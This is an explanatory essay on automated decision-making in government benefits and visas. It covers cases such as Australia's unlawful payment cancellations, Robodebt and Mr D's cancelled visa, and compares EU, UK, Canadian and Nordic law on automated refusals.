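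In the strictest stage of Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a computer automatically suspends payments to job seekers who miss a task. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, found in *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that this undermines their ability to challenge penalties. The Ombudsman recommended reviewing the process and ideally giving people five days to get in touch or explain themselves before their money stops. The employment department (DEWR) accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

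Staff already have to consider explanations from people whose payments have stopped. Under the Ombudsman's five-day proposal, they would consider the same explanations while people still had an income, which would change the order of events more than the amount of work.

### Cancelled by a computer

Australia's Department of Home Affairs uses computers to grant some visas but never to refuse one. In October 2023, however, it unlawfully cancelled a man's visa through an automated process. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes the case of the man, known as Mr D, who lived in Australia with his wife and two children. The department had refused his application for protection, and he held a bridging visa that let him stay and work while he challenged the refusal.

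One division of the appeals tribunal overturned the refusal of Mr D's application and told the department to consider it again. Three months later another division, which was dealing with his family, noted that it had no jurisdiction over Mr D because the first division had already decided his case. Someone recorded this second ruling in the department's records as a finding of no jurisdiction but left out the reason. The regulations end a bridging visa if the holder's appeal was not properly made. The computer applied that rule to the incomplete record and cancelled Mr D's bridging visa.

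Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision. Staff told Mr D to apply for a new bridging visa, then rejected his application as invalid on the mistaken ground that he had no live application for protection. They rejected his second application as invalid because nobody had revoked the cancellation. Mr D's employer had suspended him, and he and his wife told the department that the family had no income. The department replied that a decision on an application could not be reviewed, and that he should stop making new complaints about the matter. By the time it granted his third application, the family had gone without income for more than two months.

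The computer's error caused the smaller part of the harm. It could have delayed Mr D by only a few days if the first person to receive the tribunal's decision had read it. Several people had the chance to correct the cancellation, but at least some treated it as a fact they had to work around. The two later decisions were wrong, but people made them, so none of this broke the department's promise about refusals.

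The department agreed to apologise and to tell Mr D how to claim compensation. It called the event an administrative error that led to his visa "ceasing", which makes it sound as if nobody caused the loss. The Ombudsman had also recommended a review of whether the safeguards on automated decisions were sufficient. The department accepted this, but described only a review of how it had responded to the error.

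The cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework were unlawful even though, unlike in Mr D's case, a person took part. If a job seeker repeatedly missed tasks, an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decided whether there was a reasonable excuse. If the official found none and recorded the failure, the computer immediately cancelled the payment.

That was lawful until April 2022, when Parliament changed the law to say that officials "may", rather than "must", cut or cancel the payment of someone without a reasonable excuse. Officials then also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response to this person's failure. Someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up in the afternoon might have no good excuse and still not deserve to lose a month's income. The agencies changed neither the software nor the procedures, and nobody made this decision.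 The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that the employment department's policy staff had assumed its lawyers understood how the automation worked, while the lawyers had assumed the policy staff understood the effect of the new wording.

The agencies unlawfully cancelled income support 985 times, affecting 964 people, before the department paused such cancellations in July 2024. Each person lost four weeks of support and had to apply again. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

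An official considered every case but answered a different question, and the computer used that answer to make the cancellation automatically. An agency could still describe this process as human decision-making, and the 985 cancellations would have satisfied a rule that a person must be involved. To rule out this process, the rule would have had to require a person to decide on the cancellation itself.

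By December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people 872,964 Australian dollars. The average repayment of about $1,445 is close to four weeks of the lowest standard payment for job seekers, so it covers little more than the missing benefit. People who had fallen behind with rent or taken out loans had to supply further evidence, in some cases about events more than three years earlier. The Ombudsman found it unfair to make victims document an error the agencies had made.

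### Closed for not responding

When refusing someone takes effort, an agency can often close the case if the person misses a deadline. To receive Universal Credit, claimants must accept a "claimant commitment", a list of what the department expects them to do. Even people too ill to work have to accept one, usually by clicking a button in an online account. In 2022 the department refused 6% of claims because the claimant had not accepted the commitment, according to CPAG.

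The department can also end an existing award when a claimant does not accept a revised commitment. CPAG describes a single mother with a part-time job who could not use a computer. A relative had managed her online account but could no longer help. She rang the department twice to say she could not get into the account, and neither official offered to let her accept the commitment by telephone, although the law allows it. The department ended her award. In another family, with four children, the husband accepted his commitment but his wife did not realise she needed to accept one too, and the department refused the couple's claim.

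These examples come from welfare advisers, who meet people when something has gone wrong, so they illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is. When the department closed the families' cases, it knew only that someone had not clicked a button. Nobody had found that either family had too much income or savings, and a careful assessment might well have approved them.

The UK's streamlined asylum process of 2023 applied a strong form of the approvals-only rule. The Home Office could grant asylum to people of certain nationalities on the basis of a written questionnaire, but could not refuse them on it. Here too, however, a claim could end without a refusal, because the Home Office could treat it as withdrawn if the person did not return the form. A man who had left the country and a man whose questionnaire had gone to his previous address would look the same in the records, although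 the second might have been entitled to asylum and would have lost the interview meant to protect him from a hasty refusal.

Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. At each renewal, states extend a person's cover automatically if wage records and other data confirm that the person still qualifies. Everyone else must return a form to keep their cover, and those who do not may lose it. Officials call this loss of cover a procedural termination because the state has not found the person ineligible.

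A high share of procedural terminations suggests that some people are losing cover by mistake, but it doesn't show how many. Suppose a state ends cover for 100 people because it found 40 ineligible and heard nothing from the other 60. Some of the 60 will have found jobs with insurance and ignored the form. Others will have moved house, or will learn at the pharmacy that they are no longer covered. The state could estimate how many of the 60 still qualified by tracing a random sample of them, or by counting those who successfully reapply within a few months, though that count would miss eligible people who gave up.

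By January 2027, states must introduce work requirements for many adults on Medicaid, and these will use the same split. The state can confirm from existing data that some people work enough, without asking them, while others will have to send proof or show that they are exempt. A cleaner on a company payroll might meet the requirement without hearing about it, but one who works the same hours for cash in private homes would have to collect evidence from people who may not want to put anything in writing. If she can't get it, the state will record missing paperwork rather than a finding that she did not work.

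### Approved too late

Delay is hard to count because a pending application has no outcome. The Commonwealth Ombudsman gives an extreme example in *Righting refunds*, a report on visas for parents of people who live in Australia. The fees can exceed $40,000, and some applications take almost 30 years. Over that time some parents become too ill or frail to travel, and some of them withdraw and ask for a refund, so they will never live near their children even though the department has not refused them.

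The case concerns delay in general and is not evidence about automated triage, but it helps show when waiting defeats the purpose of an application. For some applicants, approval is worthless after a certain date, such as the day of a wedding, the start of a university term or, as one woman in the Canadian forums feared, the birth of a child. For others, the loss builds gradually. Each week of delay harms a claimant who needs money for food, and a parent who hopes to spend her old age with her family loses years with them even if the visa eventually comes.

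When applicants need a decision by a fixed date, such as the date of an event, the useful figure is the share who receive an approval in time. Suppose one office approves 95% of applicants but decides 30% of cases after the event, with delays unrelated to the strength of the case. Only 66.5% of its applicants get an approval they can use (0.95 × 0.70). A second office approves 80% and decides every case in time, so a larger share of its applicants get a usable approval even though its refusal rate is four times as high. If a government published only refusal rates, the first office would look far better.

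Longer delays also make applicants more likely to change address, miss a letter or give up. The agency can then record the case as closed or withdrawn rather than refused, so its refusal rate may even fall as its service gets worse.

### Counting every loss, and who could review them

The definition of an adverse decision used so far covers reductions, suspensions and cancellations as well as refusals, but it leaves out cases where nobody made a decision, such as a form that never arrived or an application that nobody has opened. The wider term "adverse outcome" includes these cases and means any result of an agency's action or inaction, with or without a decision, that leaves a person with less than they asked for or already had, or that delays a visa or benefit until it no longer serves its purpose.

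The term "adverse outcome" covers Johnson's award, suspended claims, Mr D's visa, the single mother's closed award, the parents still waiting, and partial grants. It does not imply that anyone made a mistake. If a claimant's award falls because she has had a pay rise, that is an adverse outcome, even though the new award may be correct.

One objection to such a broad definition is that no agency could employ enough people to review every adverse outcome. The Department for Work and Pensions told the Court of Appeal that Universal Credit would eventually be available to about 6.5 million households, half of them in work. If awards fell for a quarter of the working households each month, staff would have more than 800,000 reductions to review. If each review took ten minutes, the work would occupy about 1,000 full-time staff. If each took an hour and a half, the time the department said it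 needed to correct one double payday by hand, it would occupy nearly 9,000. Staff would spend nearly all of this time confirming that correct calculations were correct. The reviews would also delay payments, which are due within a week of the end of each assessment period, so the safeguard would cause adverse outcomes of its own.

The objection is convincing for monthly recalculations but much weaker for rare, severe outcomes. Australia's 985 unlawful cancellations took place over 27 months, fewer than 40 a month nationwide. A handful of officials could have asked the question that Parliament had added. At half an hour each, even the million suspensions a year would need only about 300 full-time staff, though the agencies might struggle to recruit them. The Australian government has already accepted part of the cost. In its December 2025 budget update, it announced $44 million for repairs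 to the framework, much of it for "human decision-makers" (The Point, 2026).

An agency can also count every adverse outcome without having a person review each one. If the Department for Work and Pensions had done this, it would have seen that thousands of awards were rising and falling while the claimants' jobs and families stayed the same. In 2012, officials designing Universal Credit told a minister that they were working on something similar, thresholds that would prompt staff to investigate unusual changes in earnings, but the final scheme did not include them. With such a prompt, staff would have needed to look only at the awards that changed for no apparent reason, and after a few dozen they would probably have noticed that paydays were the cause.

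More staff would not have been enough to help Johnson or Mr D, who both reached a person but did not get their problems fixed. The official who answered Johnson believed the law allowed no other decision, and the Court of Appeal later agreed with that reading. Only a change in the rules could have helped Johnson. Mr D did not need a rule change, because his lawyer had already sent the department the decision that proved the computer wrong.

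## When the law treats a refusal as a person's decision

Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives people extra rights when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. Those rights do not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. Leaving refusals to staff can protect applicants, but it also takes most refusals outside the rules on automated decisions.

In an EU city, Marta Oliveira, the cleaner whose change of jobs made her income look too high, would have more rights if a computer refused her housing allowance than if an officer did. The computer's refusal would normally be unlawful unless legislation authorised it and gave her safeguards, including the right to have a person step in. She could also ask about the logic the computer had applied. If an officer refused her after reading the file, she would have only the ordinary rights to reasons and an appeal.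 Those may be enough where appeals are quick and free, but the officer could have made the same mistake about her two wages.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. A benefit or visa office would normally need to rely on such a law.

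The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ her credit score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

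The court disagreed. It held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Because the banks relied so heavily on the score, it was itself an automated decision.

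If the score had counted as only a preparatory step, nobody would have had to explain it to OQ, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank could not have explained a calculation it had never seen. The CJEU wanted to close that gap. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it. A law authorising automated decisions must, it held, at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result.

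The text may change. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, EU governments have agreed a negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR but still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

### Whether a triage result could be the decision

A visa office that sorts applications by computer resembles SCHUFA and the bank combined. Whether its sorting counts as a decision under the ruling depends first on how strongly officers rely on it.

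The court's test can be applied to the Home Office's old colour ratings, although they predate the judgment. Officers in Croydon refused 51% of red visit applications, far from the "almost all" in the case before the court, so a red rating would probably not have counted as the decision. A green rating is more likely to have counted, since by 2019 officers were approving 99.5% of green visitor applications from Africa.

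However, the refusal rate alone does not show how strongly officers relied on the rating, because they might have refused many of the red files without seeing the colour. The court did not have to consider this, because banks refused nearly everyone with a low score. To extend the ruling to triage, an applicant would need evidence of how officers decide without the rating, which only the department could produce.

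The case also involved two organisations, and the CJEU stressed the gap this created. A single department knows how its own triage works and can be held responsible for the refusal. But the same gap can arise within one office if its officers do not know the sorting rules, as in Canada's visitor visa system. Hiding a score from officers is the better design, but it also makes it harder to argue that they drew strongly on the score, which weakens an applicant's claim to an explanation of it.

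Sorting could instead qualify as an automated decision because of its own effects before anyone approves or refuses, such as leaving a file waiting for weeks or stopping a payment. In its draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026), the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the similar example of hospital software that predicts how urgently each patient needs care and sorts patients accordingly. The ICO counts this triage as automated decision-making if no person is meaningfully involved, even though doctors will later decide how to treat everyone.

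The same reasoning would not cover every visa queue. Delay can cause a patient direct physical harm, while Suresh Rao, the first-time visitor in the earlier example, may lose nothing if an officer reaches his file in time for him to attend the wedding. If the sorting makes him miss it, the effect on him is much worse. The office might not know in advance which applicants have a fixed date.

Denise Clarke, who asked for a Universal Credit advance to pay her rent, has a stronger case. The model scores her request, and a high score pauses the payment before any employee looks at it. A short pause may be trivial for one claimant and serious for another. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) advises organisations that cannot confidently tell these people apart to apply the safeguards to all of them. It also says that automatically freezing a bank account over suspected fraud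 can be a significant decision.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. After 171 French drivers complained, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority treated even the temporary deactivations as prohibited decisions, because drivers lost income while they lasted. A benefit office that automatically suspended payments on a fraud flag would also deprive claimants of income, so the same reasoning could prohibit the suspension unless legislation authorised it with proper safeguards.

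Uber has appealed, so the courts may still reject that view. According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, the authority also required any human review to be effective and able to change the outcome. Uber could have satisfied the authority by having staff examine each suspicion before suspending anyone.

### The British test since February 2026

The UK kept Article 22 after Brexit, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about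 someone.

The old prohibition no longer applies to most decisions. Organisations can now automate significant decisions if they tell people about them, let people make representations, provide human intervention on request and let people contest the result. A department could therefore lawfully automate many refusals, subject to its other legal duties. The assurances about Universal Credit thus rest largely on policy. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. To automate refusals of a disability benefit, which depends on medical evidence, a department would also need either the claimant's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a legal basis in contract or legislation.

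The law also applies to favourable decisions. The ICO lists both approving and refusing a benefit or visa among decisions with legal effect. Parliament could have limited the safeguards to unfavourable decisions, as it did in the same section of the Act for the police and other law enforcement bodies, whose decisions are significant only if their effect is "adverse".

This produces an odd result for a department that follows the approvals-only rule. The table shows how the British test, as interpreted in the draft guidance, applies to Denise's request for an advance.

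| What happens to her request | Solely automated significant decision? | Are the four safeguards required? |
|---|---|---|
| The system pays it without staff | Probably | Yes, if so |
| The system pauses it for review | Arguably, if the delay affects her seriously | Yes, if so |
| An employee examines it and declines | No | No |
| An employee declines it without examining it | Probably | Yes, if so |

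Denise's right to contest a decision is clearest when the decision gave her the money. If an employee examines her request and declines it, she can still appeal or ask again, but she loses the safeguards when she would want them. She would have the most reason to complain in the situation in the last row, but she would have to find out that the employee had not examined her case.

According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the regulator wants people to receive enough information about an automated decision to understand it and the aspects of their own case that influenced it. Repeating a general privacy notice would not be enough. Denise could use that information to point out that the model had misread her circumstances. But if an employee refuses her request, these provisions do not entitle her even to learn that a model had selected it.

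The law treats a refusal as a person's decision only if the employee had a real part in it. The ICO expects the employee to review the decision before it takes effect, have the authority to change it, consider the relevant data, and have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. This has to happen for every decision, because occasional spot checks leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. Designing the software does not count as involvement, since that happens long before the system decides anyone's case.

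Cigna's doctors, who denied claims in an average of 1.2 seconds, would fail this test. It is less clear whether the staff who decide Universal Credit advances would pass, because they do not see the model's score and so cannot assess the reasoning behind it. But the guidance is mainly about people who review a computer's proposed decision, and these staff are supposed to make their own from the evidence. If they do, their involvement is meaningful, regardless of what they know about the model. It would be perverse to make the department show staff the score just so that they match the regulator's description of a good reviewer.

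Organisations tend to overestimate how much their own staff are involved in decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the regulator found many employers describing their recruitment software as supporting decisions when in practice nobody was meaningfully involved. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. The regulator wants them to record how a person was involved in each decision. A timestamped record of which documents an officer opened would be much better evidence than a line in a letter stating that an officer had decided.

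Article 22D also lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to require more of officers, or to declare that a quick confirmation is enough. People refused after such a confirmation would then have no claim to the safeguards.

A refusal can also fall outside the rules if the computer merely applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The regulator does not regard such a system as making its own decision. On that view, a computer that refused every applicant below a minimum age might not be making an automated decision. The calculation that cut Danielle Johnson's Universal Credit when two wages arrived together might also fall outside the rules, because it applied a fixed formula to her pay. The regulator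 does count software as making automated decisions if it uses profiling to work out whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much they should get. But the Act does not define "decision", and the effect on a claimant's rent is the same whether the computer used a prediction or a formula, so a court could take a broader view.

None of the guidance is final law. The regulator published the draft on 31 March 2026 and closed its consultation on 29 May. It had planned to publish a final version in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. But its report of 13 November still listed automated decision-making among its forthcoming work (ICO, 2026). Since May, the regulator has had a duty to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. Mondaq does not expect the code to take effect before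 2027.

### Canada's impact levels

In Canada, the federal Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers. It therefore applies to a system that only helps an officer, even if the officer signs the decision. This avoids the British problem, but the directive is an internal government policy, and applicants have much weaker means of enforcing it than they would have with a statute.

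The directive's duties increase with a system's impact level. At Levels I and II, a system may make a decision without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specified points, and a person must make the final decision, for approvals as well as refusals. IRCC placed its tool for work permits inside Canada at Level II, so the department's promise that officers make every refusal goes further than the directive requires.

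Denials trigger a duty to explain. At Level I, a department can meet this duty with a general explanation of common results, for instance on a website. From Level II upwards, anyone denied a benefit or service must be able to get a meaningful explanation of that decision, and at the two highest levels the explanation must accompany the denial. Departments must also tell people how to challenge a decision. A useful explanation for a refused visitor would include what part the triage system played.

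### What the Federal Court examines

Applicants who think software influenced their refusal can ask Canada's Federal Court for permission to have it reviewed. In Haghshenas v Canada (2023 FC 464), a man from Iran had applied for a work permit to start a business. After an officer refused him, he argued that the department had used Chinook, the spreadsheet tool that helps officers write up refusals, and that the tool's reliability was in doubt.

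Justice Henry Brown dismissed the case. He accepted that artificial intelligence (AI) had assembled some of the material, although IRCC denies that Chinook uses AI. But the evidence was that a visa officer had made the decision. The court's task was to decide from the record whether the process had been fair and the decision reasonable, with or without AI. He wrote that to hold otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

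The ruling has an advantage for applicants, who can win without proving how a secret system works. Under Vavilov (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada's leading judgment on judicial review, an official's reasons must make sense in light of the evidence and the person's main arguments. If an officer wrote that Suresh had no job when his employer's letter was in the file, the court could set the refusal aside without deciding whether the officer or a template had produced the sentence. Other judges have since taken a similar approach to Chinook, and a general complaint about the software is unlikely to succeed without evidence that it affected the particular case.

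The approach works less well for influence that leaves no trace. Suppose an officer knows that the system did not approve Suresh, becomes suspicious, and refuses him, citing weak ties to India. The reasons might be brief but defensible, and another officer might have granted the visa on the same evidence. A court that asks only whether the refusal was reasonable will not find the influence. The record may not show it either, because IRCC deleted the reports officers received in its spousal triage pilot.

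Haghshenas therefore establishes that automated sorting matters little to a court once an officer has signed a reasonable refusal. It does not establish that the sorting is fair. An applicant who wins in court usually gets only a new decision by another officer, who may receive the file through the same system.

### Countries that let a computer refuse

If an officer's signature adds so little, a government could let the computer issue the clear refusals and give people a proper review afterwards. Germany, Sweden and Finland have general laws that allow this, under different conditions.

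Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated decisions only where a specific law permits the automation and the authority has no discretion or room for evaluation. An office could automatically refuse someone who did not meet a fixed residence requirement, if legislation allowed, but could not use automation under this section to predict whether a visitor would go home.

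Section 31a of the tenth book of the German Social Code sets a separate rule for social benefits. It allows a fully automated decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must consider relevant facts that the person has supplied and that the automatic process would otherwise miss. If Marta wrote on her form that she had left one job in March and started another, a German benefit office could not lawfully ignore the note just because its software read only the wage records.

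Sweden's law is the simplest. Section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows an official, several officials together or an automated process to make a decision, and it has no separate rule for refusals. The ordinary duties to hear people and give reasons still apply, so it would be hard to use a system lawfully for refusals if it could not produce intelligible reasons.

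Finland has the most detailed conditions for automating decisions, in legislation that took effect in May 2023. An authority may automate a case if it needs no individual assessment, or if an official has already made that assessment. People must write the processing rules in advance on the basis of the law, which excludes a model that learns its own rules from past decisions. The person affected must also be able to ask the authority to correct the decision, free of charge, unless the authority has granted what they asked for.

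That exception brings back the distinction in older laws that favoured automated grants. The Finnish system would protect someone like Marta better than an approvals-only rule if the city's officers were careless, but less well if they were careful, because she would have to notice the mistake and ask for a correction instead of having an officer prevent it.

### The case for automating clear refusals

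The best candidates for automation are refusals that any careful officer would have to make. Suppose Marta's neighbour, Paul, applies for the housing allowance after living in the city for five months, but the rule requires two years and allows no exceptions. If computers could only approve applications, he might wait six weeks for an officer to refuse him. A computer could refuse him the same day and give the date it counted from and the date he could apply again. Paul could then look for other help immediately, and the officer would have more time for Marta.

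Such a refusal is also easier to check than many human ones. If the computer counted from the wrong date, Paul can see the mistake and send his old tenancy agreement. Officers can apply the same rule differently from one case to the next, while software applies it to everyone alike and lets auditors rerun every case. The ICO lists speed and consistency among the benefits of automated decisions. A reviewer who sees only disputed refusals could spend half an hour on each, whereas visa officers in Istanbul had three minutes for a first decision.

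These advantages depend on the refusal being based on a fixed rule. A model that refused Suresh because people like him often overstay could also be fast and consistent, but he would have no date or document to correct. The advantages also depend on people asking for a review, which many do not.

If a is the share of wrongly refused people who ask for a review, and r is the share of those cases that reviewers correct, then a share 1 − ar of the errors remains. Suppose officers would wrongly refuse 40 people and a computer would wrongly refuse 60. Reviewers correct 80% of the errors brought to them, and 5% of people appeal, the share Cigna expected. About 38 of the officers' wrongful refusals would remain, and about 58 of the computer's.

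The computer leaves fewer errors standing than officers do only if more of the people it refuses ask for a review. If the appeal rate against officers stays at 5%, the rate against the computer would have to exceed 45%. A button in the refusal letter might achieve that among people who are confident online, but it would do much less for the claimant who could not open her Universal Credit account. If the computer initially made fewer errors than the officers, however, fewer would remain even with the same low rate of appeals.

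### Robodebt and errors at scale

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a wrong rule can do when few people appeal. From 2015 to 2019, the government used tax records to claim that it had overpaid people's benefits. It spread each person's annual earnings evenly across the year's fortnights, although entitlement depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a student worked for ten fortnights at $1,300 each, then lost the job and correctly claimed a benefit for the other 16 fortnights of the year. The computer averages his $13,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100, the computer calculates that he was overpaid $200 in each of the 16 fortnights. He receives a demand for $3,200 that he does not owe, and has to find old payslips to disprove it.

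Officials had sometimes averaged incomes before, but automation let the department do this for far more people. The number of checks rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in Prygodicz v Commonwealth (2021), it recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme neither fair nor legal.

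The reasons could always be traced to a rule, which helped the few people who appealed. From 2017, some members of the appeals tribunal found that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge those decisions in a higher court, where a defeat would have been harder to confine to individual cases. It dropped the debts in those cases but kept using the same method on everyone else until November 2019.

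Defenders of automated refusals can fairly reply that Robodebt raised debts instead of refusing claims, and that its rule had no basis in law. Finland's conditions are meant to prevent this kind of failure by requiring people to derive the rules from legislation before a system uses them. Requiring human signatures might have slowed the scheme, but officials who believed in averaging could still have signed the demands. It would be more useful to require an agency that loses a case about an automated rule to stop using the rule until it has checked the cases of everyone else affected.

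### How people react to refusals by machines

Experiments on consumers give little support to the idea that applicants would rather hear bad news from a person, which governments assume when they let only people refuse applications. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies in which people learned that an algorithm or a human had accepted or rejected them, for example for a loan or a club membership. Those who were accepted reacted less positively if an algorithm had decided, but the difference was smaller among those who were rejected.

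The researchers tested the explanation that people like to think an acceptance reflects something good about them, and find this easier to believe when a person made the decision. They can blame a rejection on the decision-maker, whether that is a person or a computer. These findings suggest that automating only approvals removes humans from the decisions where people most appreciate them, while keeping them for refusals, where their involvement matters less to people.

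Perceived intentions matter too. In *Bad News? Send an AI. Good News? Send a Human* (2023), Garvey, Kim and Duhachek found that people responded better to a disappointing price offer from an AI than from a person, because they were less likely to think the AI selfish. Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, found that people thought algorithms about as fair as managers at scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff, which they believed needed human judgement. Paul might accept a computer's count of his months in the city more readily than Suresh would accept its prediction of whether he will go home.

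These studies are much weaker evidence about visas and benefits than about shops and banks. Most participants were imagining a situation or had little at stake, and a person who dislikes one bank can try another, whereas Denise has no other department to ask for an advance. She may care far more about getting the money that day than whether an algorithm can appreciate her. A claimant who has had a bad experience with a benefits office might even prefer the computer, while someone from a group that past systems treated unfairly might trust it less.

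The experiments also mostly measured how people felt about a company, but what matters most after a wrongful refusal is whether the person challenges it. Claimants who react calmly because they see a computer's refusal as neutral and final may be less likely to ask for a review, which would leave more of its mistakes uncorrected. An agency that already issues automated refusals could test this by randomly varying how prominently its letters explain that a computer made the decision and that a person will review it on request, then counting how many people with a good case ask for a review.
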